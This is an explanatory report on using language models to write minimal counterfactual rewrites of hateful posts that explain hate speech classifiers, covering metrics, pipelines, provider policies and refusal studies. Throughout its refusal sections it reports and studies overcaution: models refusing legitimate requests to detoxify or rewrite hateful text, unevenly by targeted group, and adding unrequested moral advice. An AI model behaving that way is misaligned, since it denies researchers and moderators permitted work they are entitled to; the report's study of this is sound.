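# Using large language models to write counterfactual versions of hateful text: refusals and over-correction

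## What is a counterfactual rewrite of a hateful text, and what makes one good?

A counterfactual rewrite of a hateful text changes as little of the original as possible while still changing its label, usually from "hateful" to "not hateful". Researchers use such rewrites to show people why a hate speech classifier flagged a post, and to train better classifiers. Writing them by hand is slow. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites an early project in which one counterfactual took four to five minutes to write and check, at a cost of about $0.80. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write one in seconds, but they sometimes refuse to work on hateful text, and when they comply they often rewrite far more than the change of label requires.

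### Classifiers and the people who question them

A hate speech classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to be hateful. Commercial services return a separate score for each category of abuse. The platform chooses a threshold and decides whether to delete texts that score above it, add a warning label, put them behind an age barrier or send them to a human moderator. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective API, a service from the Alphabet subsidiary Jigsaw, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. Many of these tools measure toxicity, which is broader than hate speech. A toxic comment is rude or disrespectful to anyone, while hate speech attacks people as members of a group, for instance by race, religion or gender.

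In 2024 Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services that detect hate and found that the services often rely on group names such as "black". The services missed much of the hate that contained no slurs, and they flagged posts that argued against hate or reclaimed a slur. Of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them toxic, Google's service marked 385 as toxic.

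People affected by such a verdict seldom learn what produced it. *Explain the Flag* (2026) observes that most detection systems concentrate on removing content, and Dhara and Sheth (2026) discuss in *Beyond Accuracy* how moderators and users often cannot follow the classifier's logic. Moderators want to know whether to trust the flag, and users want to know what was wrong with their post. In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users clear and specific reasons when they remove or restrict content, as Munch (2023) summarises in *DSA*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these statements of reasons as a tool for understanding and challenging decisions. Outside auditors usually see only a commercial service's inputs and outputs, and have to work out from those whether a group name changes the verdict.

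### The definition

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a kind of explanation that suits all of these readers. In its main example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The customer understands the decision a little better, has grounds to contest it and sees what to change next time, without anyone having to explain how the model works internally.

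For text, let f be the target classifier, meaning the hate speech detector whose decisions need explaining. Let x be the original post, x′ a candidate rewrite, and d(x, x′) a distance that grows with the amount of change. The counterfactual rewrite x* is then

x* = argmin d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

A counterfactual rewrite is the text closest to the original that the classifier labels differently. When shown to a person, it is called a counterfactual explanation. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, illustrate this with film reviews. When "I loved the movie" is changed to "I hated the movie", a sentiment classifier switches from positive to negative, which shows the reader that the verb determined the label.

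When the verdict comes from a score s(x) and a threshold t, the counterfactual x′ of a flagged post must satisfy s(x′) < t. Two platforms that use the same scoring service with different thresholds can therefore have different counterfactuals for the same post, and the stricter platform may need a larger edit.

The formula includes a minimum because a text with the opposite label isn't necessarily a useful counterfactual. Without the minimum, "Have a nice day" would count as a counterfactual for every flagged text, though it wouldn't explain why any of them was flagged. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measure this problem for tabular data. Their "excess distance", d(x, x′) − d(x, x*), is how much farther the rewrite x′ is from the original x than the closest valid rewrite x* is. They could compute it because each of their data sets had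 fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. Nobody can list all possible tweets, so for text x* normally can't be found, and researchers compare rewriters with one another or with people.

Some methods replace the constraint with a penalty. Wang and colleagues describe these methods as minimising d(x, x′) + λ·ℓ(f(x′), y′), where y′ is the wanted label, ℓ measures how far the classifier is from giving that label, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A larger λ makes the label more likely to flip but allows larger edits.

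### One word in a tweet

In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) prepared a very clear example for an experiment on people doing moderation work. They used a tweet that opens with "Best solution of corona", addresses Donald Trump, and ends "this will scare the shit out of chinese virus!" Their classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa they had trained on tweets about COVID-19, labelled the tweet as anti-Asian hate. When they replaced "chinese" with "corona", the label changed to not hateful.

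The tweet has 16 words, including two user handles, and the edit replaces one word. This is the smallest possible edit in whole words, although some other one-word change might also flip the label. The rewrite keeps the swear word and the reference to the virus, which the tweet had already called "corona" in its first sentence. It removes only the nationality, so with the other fifteen words held fixed, the hate label depended on that.

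This result fits a classifier that had learned to catch the phrase "chinese virus", which blames a people for a disease, but it also fits one that reacts to any mention of China. Another tweet in the study slightly supports the second explanation: the classifier wrongly marked "Shut up. Taiwan is not China" as hate, though the rude opening may have contributed. Nguyen and colleagues had also picked the tweets that the classifier flagged with the least confidence. Changing one word can be enough to reverse the label of a tweet near the threshold, but a post with a high score may need much more editing.

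The researchers wrote the counterfactuals themselves because ChatGPT's version of this tweet differed too much from the original. They drafted two candidates per tweet and ran both through the classifier to find one that flipped the label.

### Measuring a rewrite

The basic measure is the label flip rate, the share of rewrites that receive the intended label. Studies assign this label in different ways, and Wang and colleagues list human annotators, separately trained models and votes among several models. When a rewrite is meant to explain a classifier's decision, the label must come from that classifier.

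Researchers usually measure minimality by the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They count these edits in words or in tokens, the word pieces that language models process. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) uses the token count for rewrites of sexist and hateful texts. Dividing the distance by the length of the text makes long and short posts comparable, and gives 1/16, or about 0.06, for the tweet.

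Edit distance counts every word swap equally, so replacing "shit" with "hell" scores the same as replacing "chinese" with "corona". To measure content preservation, researchers therefore turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A value near 1 means similar content. But this single number does not show whether the hateful claim changed or the topic did. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) uses a more precise test for texts that express opinions on several aspects of something. It flips the sentiment about one aspect and checks that the predicted sentiment about every other aspect stays the same. An equivalent test for hate speech would check whether the post still concerns the same people and the same subject after the hostile claim is removed.

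Fluency, the last of the common measures, is how natural the rewrite reads. Its usual proxy is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that a language model such as GPT-2 gives to each token, given the ones before it. Lower values mean more predictable text. Tweets often have dropped articles and odd spellings, so a polished paraphrase can score better than a faithful one-word edit.

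No rewriter is likely to score best on every measure. Wang and colleagues note that requiring rewrites to stay close to the original typically lowers the flip rate. McAleese and Keane found that language models write natural counterfactuals for sentiment and question-answering data, but that these often fail to change the classifier's prediction.

All of these figures also depend on which rewrites are included in the average. Coverage is the share of inputs for which a rewriter returns something usable. Polyjuice, a counterfactual generator based on GPT-2, returned nothing for 553 of the 1,244 sexist texts that Sen and colleagues gave it, so its coverage was about 56%. Quality scores for the remaining texts exclude those 553 failures. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* computes most of its quality scores after filtering but counts its yield before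 filtering, so readers can see how much the filter discarded.

### The classifier's label and a person's judgement

The f in the formula is a classifier, and a person may disagree with its label. One tweet in the study by Nguyen and colleagues calls Chinese people cowards and losers and ends with the hashtag #ChineseVirus. Deleting the hashtag changes the classifier's label to not hateful, but the insult is still there, and most readers would still call the tweet hateful.

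People also disagree with one another about what is hateful. Some researchers accept this disagreement among annotators as legitimate because they treat hate as subjective. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), a study of professional moderators, rejects that approach for moderation, where each post needs a single decision, and uses a written policy as the standard. The same post can therefore be hateful to a reader, allowed under the policy and flagged by the classifier.

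Wang and colleagues hold that a counterfactual should ideally change the label for people as well as for the model. They say this distinguishes it from an adversarial example, an edit that fools the model while people notice no difference. This ideal is too strict as a rule for explaining classifiers. If deleting a hashtag is enough to make a classifier label a hateful insult as not hateful, the classifier has a serious gap, and an auditor would miss it if the rewriter discarded every such case.

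### Three tasks with similar prompts

Changing a hateful text slightly so that it is no longer hateful can help explain a classifier, augment training data, or detoxify the text. Results for one of these purposes may not hold for the others.

Data augmentation adds the rewrite to a training set alongside the original, with the opposite label. This counterfactually augmented data should train a new classifier to rely on what makes a text hateful instead of on the group name that both versions share. A person has to decide the label, because a rewrite that is still hateful but labelled "not hateful" trains the classifier to miss hateful text. Sen and colleagues assumed that their automatic rewrites had flipped the label, in order to imitate a process without human checks. They concluded that the rewrites from two of their three generators probably changed too little and were mislabelled. Large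 edits are less of a worry in this task. Younus, in *AI and Content Moderation for Online Hate Speech*, even considers it a strength of ChatGPT's free-form rewrites that they go beyond basic edits.

Detoxification means rewriting a toxic text so that it is no longer toxic but keeps its meaning. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) shows how close this is to the formula above by using a toxicity classifier as f and a counterfactual generator to detoxify the text. In one example, the generator replaces a swear word with "hell" but also changes "you" to "they". This removes the toxicity but makes the sentence about somebody else, so the method needs a further step to undo such changes.

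Detoxification must keep a text's meaning, whereas a counterfactual rewrite may change the hateful claim but nothing else. ToxiGen, a data set of largely machine-generated statements, contains a sentence that asserts "a direct correlation" between the melanin in people's skin and their worth. The sentence has no rude word to soften, and the racist claim is its whole meaning, so detoxification in the strict sense has nothing to preserve. A counterfactual rewrite can reverse the claim by replacing "a" with "no", and running the result through the target classifier will show whether the label changes. In the "chinese virus" tweet, detoxification would have to remove or soften "shit", while the counterfactual keeps the word because removing it was not necessary to change the label.

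### From flagged post to explanation

An explanation pipeline, the chain that leads from a flagged post to something a reader can use, has up to six steps:

1. The target classifier labels a post as hateful.
2. A program estimates which words contributed most to the label. Some pipelines skip this.
3. A rewriter produces one or more candidates.
4. The target classifier labels each candidate.
5. A filter drops candidates that failed to flip the label or read badly, and keeps the closest of the rest.
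6. The reader sees the original beside the rewrite, with the changed words highlighted.

A large language model is usually used for step 3. The prompts in *FitCF* (2025) are typical. They state the classifier's label, list words that might have led to it, and ask for "minimal changes" and for the edited text alone. Some methods also use the language model for step 2, to pick out the important words. *iFlip* (2026) adds a loop from step 4 back to step 3, so that feedback on a failed candidate goes into the next prompt. Further rounds can also make the result worse. In one *iFlip* example, where the task was to make one sentence contradict another, the second round produced the wanted label, but the third and fourth added more words and lost it.

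If the language model refuses at step 3, the later steps have no rewrite to process, and the failure is visible. Over-correction can go unnoticed because step 4 checks only the label, so a rewrite that drops the tweet's subject altogether can pass as easily as a one-word edit.

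## How often do language models refuse to rewrite hateful text?

The more often a language model refuses to rewrite hateful posts, the fewer flagged posts can get an explanation. The most detailed figures are for detoxification. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026), nine language models refused to detoxify between 2.7% and 32.5% of English posts, depending on the model and the data set. Rates differ this much partly because models refuse posts on some subjects more often than on others, and partly because researchers count refusals in different ways.

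### Nine models and one prompt

The nine models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI and seven open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Each received the instruction "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning", with no system prompt and with default settings. The posts came from three English collections, with about 20,000 from Davidson, 12,000 from HateXplain and 15,000 from ParaDetox. Im and colleagues removed only the posts labelled neutral or normal, so some of the remaining posts are offensive but not hateful.

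They call a refusal false when the request was legitimate. Let g(x) = 1 for a request that a model ought to decline, such as one to endorse hate, and g(x) = 0 for a legitimate one. The toxicity of the post itself does not affect g, because a request to remove hate has to contain some. For the model's answer y, let r(y) = 1 if it declines the task, and s(y) = 1 if it adds warnings or moral advice that nobody asked for. Then:

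- false refusal: g(x) = 0 and r(y) = 1
- partial refusal: r(y) = 0 and s(y) = 1

The published refusal rates count both full and partial refusals. A partial refusal still contains a rewrite, which a person or program could extract from the surrounding advice, so the rates overstate how often a model returned no rewrite.

Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, classified each answer as a refusal or not. To check its labels, two people labelled 200 of the same answers. Phi-4's labels matched their consensus on 87% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). The two people agreed with each other on 94.5%, with a kappa of 0.88.

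The 87% agreement is good enough to tell a high refusal rate from a low one, but the low rates are uncertain. Half of the 200 answers were ones that Phi-4 had flagged as refusals, whereas in the full data unflagged answers far outnumber flagged ones. If Phi-4 missed even a few refusals per hundred unflagged answers, a low measured rate would be well below the true one. For example, 87% agreement could mean that Phi-4 wrongly flagged 21 of the 100 flagged answers and missed 5 refusals among the other 100. A measured rate of 2.7% would then correspond to a true rate of about 7%, and a measured 32.5% to about 29%.

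Refusal rates on Davidson ran from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B to 16.9% for Mistral, and on ParaDetox from 3.7% for Mixtral to 20.1% for Gemma 3 27B. Refusals were most common on HateXplain, with rates of 11.8% for GPT-4o mini, 19.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 26.4% for Mistral and 32.5% for Mixtral. Of the nine models, Mixtral had the lowest rate on ParaDetox and the highest on HateXplain. Neither size nor model family explained the differences, and it makes little sense to call one model cautious and another permissive without specifying which posts they were asked to rewrite.

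Im and colleagues suspect that HateXplain draws more refusals because its posts name many more social groups. This is plausible, but the three collections also differ in other ways. A direct test would change only the group name in otherwise identical posts.

### Which posts the models refused

Within each data set, the models tended to refuse the more toxic posts. Davidson posts scored an average of 0.84 out of 1 on a toxicity classifier, and the posts each model refused scored higher than that, except for Mistral's, which matched the average. The refused HateXplain posts also scored well above the average for their set. The pattern held on ParaDetox for every model except Mistral and Gemma 2 9B. It reverses between data sets, since HateXplain has the lowest toxicity scores of the three and the highest refusal rates. Toxicity scores are therefore a poor guide to how many posts in a data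 set a model will refuse.

Swear words mattered less. They appeared in about half of the refused Davidson posts, 60% of the refused ParaDetox posts and only 20% of the refused HateXplain posts. Each share alone is weak evidence, because if half of all Davidson posts contained swearing, about half of the refused ones would too, even if swearing had no effect on refusals. The comparison between collections is better evidence, because the models refused most often on HateXplain, where swearing was least common among the refused posts.

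*Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025) studied a related task, in which language models replied to hateful posts instead of rewriting them. Only a model from Cohere refused, for at most 0.9% of the posts in a data set. It was particularly sensitive to gendered insults such as "whore".

The length and grammatical complexity of a post predicted almost nothing about whether a model would refuse to rewrite it. Im and colleagues compared refused posts with all posts by number of tokens, number of clauses and depth of the parse tree, which grows as phrases nest inside one another. The distributions largely overlapped. GPT-4o mini and the Gemma and Qwen models were slightly more likely to refuse shorter posts, and Mistral was slightly more likely to refuse longer ones.

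The clearest differences concerned the people or subject that a post attacks. Phi-4 sorted the posts into categories taken from HolisticBias, a list of terms for social groups, and Im and colleagues then computed a bias ratio for each category. If N_c of the N posts in a data set belong to category c, and F_c of the F refused posts do, the ratio is

R_c = (F_c / F) / (N_c / N)

The numerator is the category's share of the refusals and the denominator is its share of the data. A value of 1 means that the model refused posts in this category about as often as posts in general. The same formula can be rearranged as

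R_c = (F_c / N_c) / (F / N)

which is the refusal rate within the category divided by the overall refusal rate.

In a data set of 1,000 posts, 100 of them about nationality, a model that refuses 10% of all posts would make 100 refusals. Without any bias, about 10 of those would concern nationality. The average ratio for nationality was 1.63, which raises the number to about 16, or 16% of the posts on nationality. The table applies the same calculation to three other categories and shows how far the nine models differed.

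| Category | Mean R_c | Lowest model | Highest model | Refusal rate if the overall rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 | 1.22 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1.94 (Mistral) | 16.3% |
| Religion | 1.49 | 1.15 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1.81 (Mistral) | 14.9% |
| Political ideology | 1.36 | 1.11 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1.52 (Gemma 3 27B) | 13.6% |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 | 0.73 (Mixtral) | 0.90 (Qwen3 30B) | 8.1% |

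The models were thus about twice as likely to refuse to rewrite a post about nationality as one about gender. For these four categories, the effect went in the same direction in all nine models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training. Results differed for sexual orientation, where GPT-4o mini refused more often than for other posts (a ratio of 1.43) and Mixtral refused less often (0.70).

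These ratios don't isolate the effect of a post's subject on refusals. Phi-4 could give a post several labels, so a post that abuses Muslim immigrants counts under both religion and nationality, regardless of which led to the refusal. The ratios also don't control for toxicity. If posts about nationality are more toxic on average, some of the 1.63 comes from their toxicity rather than their subject.

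### Five other languages

Im and colleagues repeated the test with five of the models on French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean posts. Refusal rates were highest for Spanish, at above 40% for Gemma 2 9B, which is higher than any English result. They were lowest for Chinese, down to 0.44% for GPT-4o mini.

Each language had its own data set, so the authors warn that they cannot isolate the effect of language, and Spanish itself may not be what provokes refusals. The Spanish refusals also contained swearing more often than the others. For Qwen 2.5 7B, over 30% of them did, compared with 2% to 7% in German, Korean and Chinese. The authors think refusal rates were low in Chinese because the models' safety training centres on English, so they probably fail to recognise much of the abuse.

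Political ideology was the most over-represented category in French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. In German it was race and ethnicity.

### A third of the posts in ParaDeHate

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *LLM in the Loop*. They built ParaDeHate, a data set that pairs hateful posts with detoxified versions written by GPT-4o mini. (Two of them, Yuan and Färber, also worked on the nine-model study.) They chose GPT-4o mini over the larger GPT-4o after a trial with 20 toxic texts, in which GPT-4o mini complied with 80% of the requests and GPT-4o with 70%. The difference is two texts, which is far too few to rank the models.

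Yuan and colleagues submitted 11,905 hateful posts to GPT-4o mini, which at first refused to rewrite 4,103 of them, or 34%. They retried these posts with a much longer prompt that described the model's role as promoting respectful communication and forbade commentary. This recovered 474 posts, about one refusal in nine. They dropped the other 3,629 posts, 30% of the total, because the model never rewrote them.

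Even the figure of 474 may overstate how much the new prompt helped. The model ran at a temperature of 0.6, so the same request could produce different answers. It might have rewritten some of these posts if the researchers had repeated the first prompt.

The remaining 8,276 pairs give a coverage of about 70%, higher than the 56% that Polyjuice reached on sexist texts. The count of refusals may be too high, however. After rewriting, the same model was supposed to discard rewrites that had lost the original meaning or were still toxic, but 11,905 minus 4,103 plus 474 is exactly 8,276, which leaves no discarded rewrites. Either every rewrite passed both checks, or the 4,103 "refusals" include some rewrites that failed them.

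GPT-4o mini refused only 11.8% of the HateXplain posts in the nine-model study, even though that study also counted partial refusals. The choice of posts probably explains much of the gap with ParaDeHate. ParaDeHate took only posts labelled as hate, and half of them came from the CreHate collection, from which Yuan and colleagues kept only posts that annotators from five world regions had all judged hateful. The nine-model study also included milder, offensive posts. In an explanation pipeline, the rewriter receives whatever the target classifier flags, so a classifier that flags only severe hate would give it a mix closer to ParaDeHate's.

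### How researchers detect a refusal

*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing chatbots, lists three ways to find refusals automatically: searching for fixed phrases such as "I cannot", using a classifier trained to recognise refusals, and prompting a general language model to judge each answer.

Searching for refusal phrases takes little compute, but it misses polite or indirect refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared this method with human labels on 200 answers that 32 models gave to biology questions. A standard list of 31 phrases found 53 of the 94 refusals and wrongly flagged about 4 of the other 106 answers. A judge model trained to detect refusals found 93% of them, and it agreed with people almost as well (a kappa of 0.80) as they agreed with one another (0.81). With the phrase list's error rates, a true refusal rate of 30% would appear as about 20%, and a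 true rate of 3% as about 5%. Phrase search can therefore hide nearly half of the difference between a model that refuses often and one that rarely does.

Rewriting makes these false alarms more likely, because the answer is supposed to be a version of someone else's post. *TriEval* (2026), a set of tests for bias and toxicity, counts every answer that contains "harmful" or "inappropriate" as a refusal. That rule would count a detoxified post printed by Yuan and colleagues as a refusal, although it is a complete rewrite of an insult, because it includes the sentence "It seems inappropriate to involve yourself in matters that do not concern you." The list of refusal phrases in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) contains "I don't", which begins many ordinary tweets, but people reviewed the answers after the phrase search. The study avoided judge models because they may refuse to process sensitive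 text, a risk that also applies to hate speech.

Trained classifiers do better than phrase search on clear cases. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected answers to the 450 prompts of *XSTest* (2023), which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe, such as how to "annihilate" bed bugs. Where three human annotators agreed, the classifier WildGuard matched them on 96% of the answers, and phrase search matched them on 90%.

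The people disagreed with each other on the remaining 11% of answers. Many of these answers gave partial help, for example by declining to give specific pest control advice but offering general information. *XSTest* had already found that GPT-4 struggled to judge partial refusals. The rates from Im and colleagues include this kind of answer, although their two annotators agreed unusually well. Differences between studies may therefore depend on what each study counts as a refusal. Rankings within a single study are more reliable. In *XSTest*, human annotation, phrase search and GPT-4 all ranked the models in the same order.

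In *SynthDetoxM*, a study of detoxification in four languages, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) trained their own refusal classifier on artificial examples of refusals and normal answers. They then ranked the remaining rewrites by multiplying a non-toxicity score by the similarity to the original. A refusal that the classifier misses is non-toxic but has little in common with the post, so its product is low. A rewrite that drops most of the original content also gets a low product. This score can keep both out of a data set, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected answers were refusals.

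### Newer models

All nine models in the study by Im and colleagues date from 2025 or earlier, and the most detailed figures come from GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. No study appears to have published how often a model released in 2026 refuses to remove hate from text.

The closest figures are for editing ordinary posts on political and social subjects. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, released in 2026, to improve tweets on subjects such as abortion, feminism and Donald Trump, and to draft new posts from single-sentence arguments. Some of the source texts contained hate speech or other offensive language, and the models refused to work on some of these.

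| Model | Refusals when improving a tweet | Refusals when drafting from an argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.45% | 0.86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8.89% | 1.11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03% | 0.24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.84% | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60% | 0.26% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.85% | 0.33% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.57% | 0.40% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.32% | 0.09% |

Gemma 3 27B, which was tested in both studies, refused 0.84% of these tweets but 20.1% of the toxic texts in ParaDetox. Most of the gap probably comes from the texts, since few people would call the average tweet about climate change toxic. Tsirtsis and colleagues' method also lowered the refusal rates they measured. They used a Llama model to identify refusals, which they found more reliable than keywords, and told it to accept any answer that could itself be a social media post, "even if it is moralizing",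 so many partial refusals would be accepted. For most of the models, they also started the answer with "Final post:", which leaves less room for an apology.

The judge counted empty and garbled answers as refusals, so the 8.89% for gpt-oss-20b may include technical failures. GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, refused to edit only 0.45% of contentious tweets, but this figure does not measure how often it would refuse if every post were hateful.

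Newer models do not refuse less on every subject. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments in text, counted an answer as a refusal when the provider's content filter blocked it. The filter blocked four Claude models from 2026 on between 41% and 80% of the items, and the stated reason was cybersecurity content in 99% of these cases. Those rates do not measure refusals on hate speech, but they illustrate how much a current model's refusals depend on the subject.

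Refusal rates can also vary with the model version and the interface. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked chatbots to rate an ethnonationalist claim presented as science. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 attempts through its website and in none through the programming interface. GPT-5.1 Chat refused 6 of 20 attempts through the programming interface in one round of tests and 3 of 20 in the next, and its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, refused none. Anyone who plans to explain a classifier's decisions with a language model's rewrites therefore needs to measure refusals on the posts that classifier flags, using the same model version and interface they will use for the rewrites.

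## Why would a model refuse a request to remove hate?

A language model may refuse to remove hate from a post because its provider's rules forbid the request, because it learned in training to decline text that looks hateful, or because a separate moderation filter blocked the exchange. OpenAI's published rules allow most such requests and Anthropic's do not prohibit them, so training and filters are the more likely causes.

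### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how its models should behave. The first draft (2024) contained a broad exception for text that the user supplies. Under it, models "should never refuse the task of transforming or analyzing content" of this kind, provided they add no significant new information. The exception overrode the draft's ban on slurs, which OpenAI had grouped with erotica and gore as content unsuitable for work.

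The draft also had rules against giving unrequested advice and against changing anything in a text that the user had not asked the model to change. When the model's output went straight into another program, the model was to follow the instruction "without comment".

In February 2025 OpenAI narrowed the exception. Under the new clause, "Comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content", models should "comply with limited requests to transform or analyze content" supplied by the user, even if the output would otherwise break the rules. OpenAI dropped the word "never" and did not define "limited". It gave three reasons for keeping the exception: someone who already has a text can do little more harm with a transformed copy, other tools can translate or spell-check it anyway, and there are legitimate uses, such as content moderation and annotation.

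The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* keeps this clause and makes it a "root" rule, which no developer or user can override. The clause on hate is also a root rule. Under it, models "must not generate hateful content targeting protected groups", including "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes". They may refer to hateful content for critical, analytical or educational purposes if they do so objectively and don't endorse it.

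OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise two later updates, from December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to these clauses. Both updates included small unlisted edits, so the current wording may differ slightly.

These rules allow a counterfactual rewrite that removes all the hate. The clause on hate restricts what a model writes. Once "corona" replaces "chinese", the "chinese virus" tweet contains no attack on a protected group, so the model does not need the exception for transformations.

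The rules are less clear when some of the hate survives the edit, as in the tweet that passed the classifier without its #ChineseVirus hashtag but still insulted Chinese people. The exception probably covers such a rewrite, because deleting a hashtag adds nothing hateful and the Model Spec lists hate under "sensitive content", which models may produce when they transform a user's own text. However, OpenAI's examples of transformations, such as translating, summarising and correcting grammar, mostly preserve the meaning, whereas a counterfactual rewrite changes it on purpose. The Model Spec tells models to "default to inaction" when two root rules conflict, so a model that treats the two clauses as conflicting here should refuse.

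Some of the detoxification refusals that Im and colleagues counted as false may have been reasonable responses to their prompt. It told models to preserve the original meaning, so when a post's whole meaning is racist, a model that follows the prompt will write a politely worded racist claim. A request for a counterfactual rewrite instead asks the model to change the hateful claim, so models might refuse it less often. Nobody appears to have compared the two requests on the same posts.

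In 2025 OpenAI changed the recommended answer to one example in its Model Spec from a refusal to a rewrite. In the example, a user asks for an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn that excludes white people. In February the recommended answer was a one-line refusal. By October it was a complete advertisement without the exclusion, introduced by a sentence explaining the omission. OpenAI had meanwhile adopted what it calls safe completion, in which the model helps with the acceptable part of a request. A model that behaves this way already turns discriminatory requests into acceptable text, even for users who did not ask it to.

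### Anthropic's policy

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. It governs what customers do with the Claude models, while the Model Spec governs how OpenAI's models respond. Customers may not use Claude to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior", or to promote discrimination on grounds such as race, caste or disability. The section on hate has no exception for transforming text, but a researcher who only removes hate from posts doesn't need one, because that does none of the things the policy prohibits there.

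A different clause could restrict how the researcher uses the rewrites. It requires customers to get Anthropic's authorisation before they use Claude's outputs to train an AI model. A platform could show Claude's rewrites to its moderators as explanations, but on a literal reading it would need permission to add them to a classifier's training data.

Anthropic also warns that its real-time safeguards may block some outputs, and that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation of the Usage Policy".

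### Why written rules do not settle the matter

Neither company's document is a reliable guide to what its models will do. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a public framework for model behaviour, but "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In May 2024 OpenAI had not yet used the first draft in training, although it had based parts of the draft on guidance already in use. GPT-4o mini, which refused about a third of the posts in ParaDeHate, came out that July. Its refusals conflict with the draft's "never refuse" rule, but OpenAI may not have trained the model on it.

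*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely models follow their makers' published principles. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each principle and language models to judge the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's principles in 84% of its tests, and Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with Google's in 64%. The paper gives GPT-4.1's compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec as 79% in one place and 74% in another. The researchers selected prompts that would produce a mix of compliant and non-compliant answers, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The averages also cover every principle, including those on optimism and medical advice, not only those on hate.

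The version of the Model Spec tested in the study asked for short refusals without preaching. GPT models mostly did this, while Claude models often gave long refusals with comments that a reader could take as judgemental. Claude models followed the Model Spec better overall, so a model that obeys most of a provider's rules can still moralise when it refuses.

### How training can tie refusals to hateful words

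Providers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and by rewarding the answers that human raters or other models prefer. Most of the refused requests have both a harmful purpose and words associated with harm, so a model can learn to respond to the words instead of the purpose.

Suppose 1,000 training requests contain a slur. In 950, the user wants hateful content, and in the other 50, the user wants to translate, classify or clean up someone else's words. A model that refuses every request containing a slur will be right on 95% of these requests without distinguishing between the two purposes. The other 50 examples could correct this, but only if the human raters marked the helpful answers as right and the training gave these few cases enough weight.

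Some hate speech classifiers similarly rely on group names. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, attribute this partly to training data in which texts about some groups are more often toxic. A model that rewrites hateful text can therefore have the same weakness as the classifier whose decisions it should help to explain.

Tests first revealed over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests, in prompts with ordinary words. *XSTest* attributed many such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model reacts to a word like "kill" even when the user wants to kill a computer process. *OR-Bench* (2024) extended the approach to about 80,000 prompts, which a language model made by rewriting harmful requests as harmless ones that still sounded harmful. Models that refused a larger share of harmful prompts generally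 refused more of the harmless ones too. Both tests consist mainly of requests that only sound harmful. A request to remove hate contains real hate but has a harmless purpose, so a model could do well on either benchmark and still refuse to rewrite hateful posts.

The study by Im and colleagues, which is more relevant here, used the same instruction for every post. Whether a model refused or rewrote a post therefore depended mainly on the post, with some random variation between answers. Refusals were more closely associated with the group a post attacked than with its swearing, so if training created a verbal trigger, it is probably a hostile sentence about a named group rather than rude words.

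*Think Before Refusal* offers some evidence for the training explanation and a possible remedy. It compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that taught models to reflect on whether a request was safe before answering it. Across 15 base models, those trained to reflect made fewer false refusals and remained about as safe. This is consistent with some false refusals happening because the model starts to refuse before taking the user's purpose into account. The study used general requests, so the benefit for hateful posts is an extrapolation.

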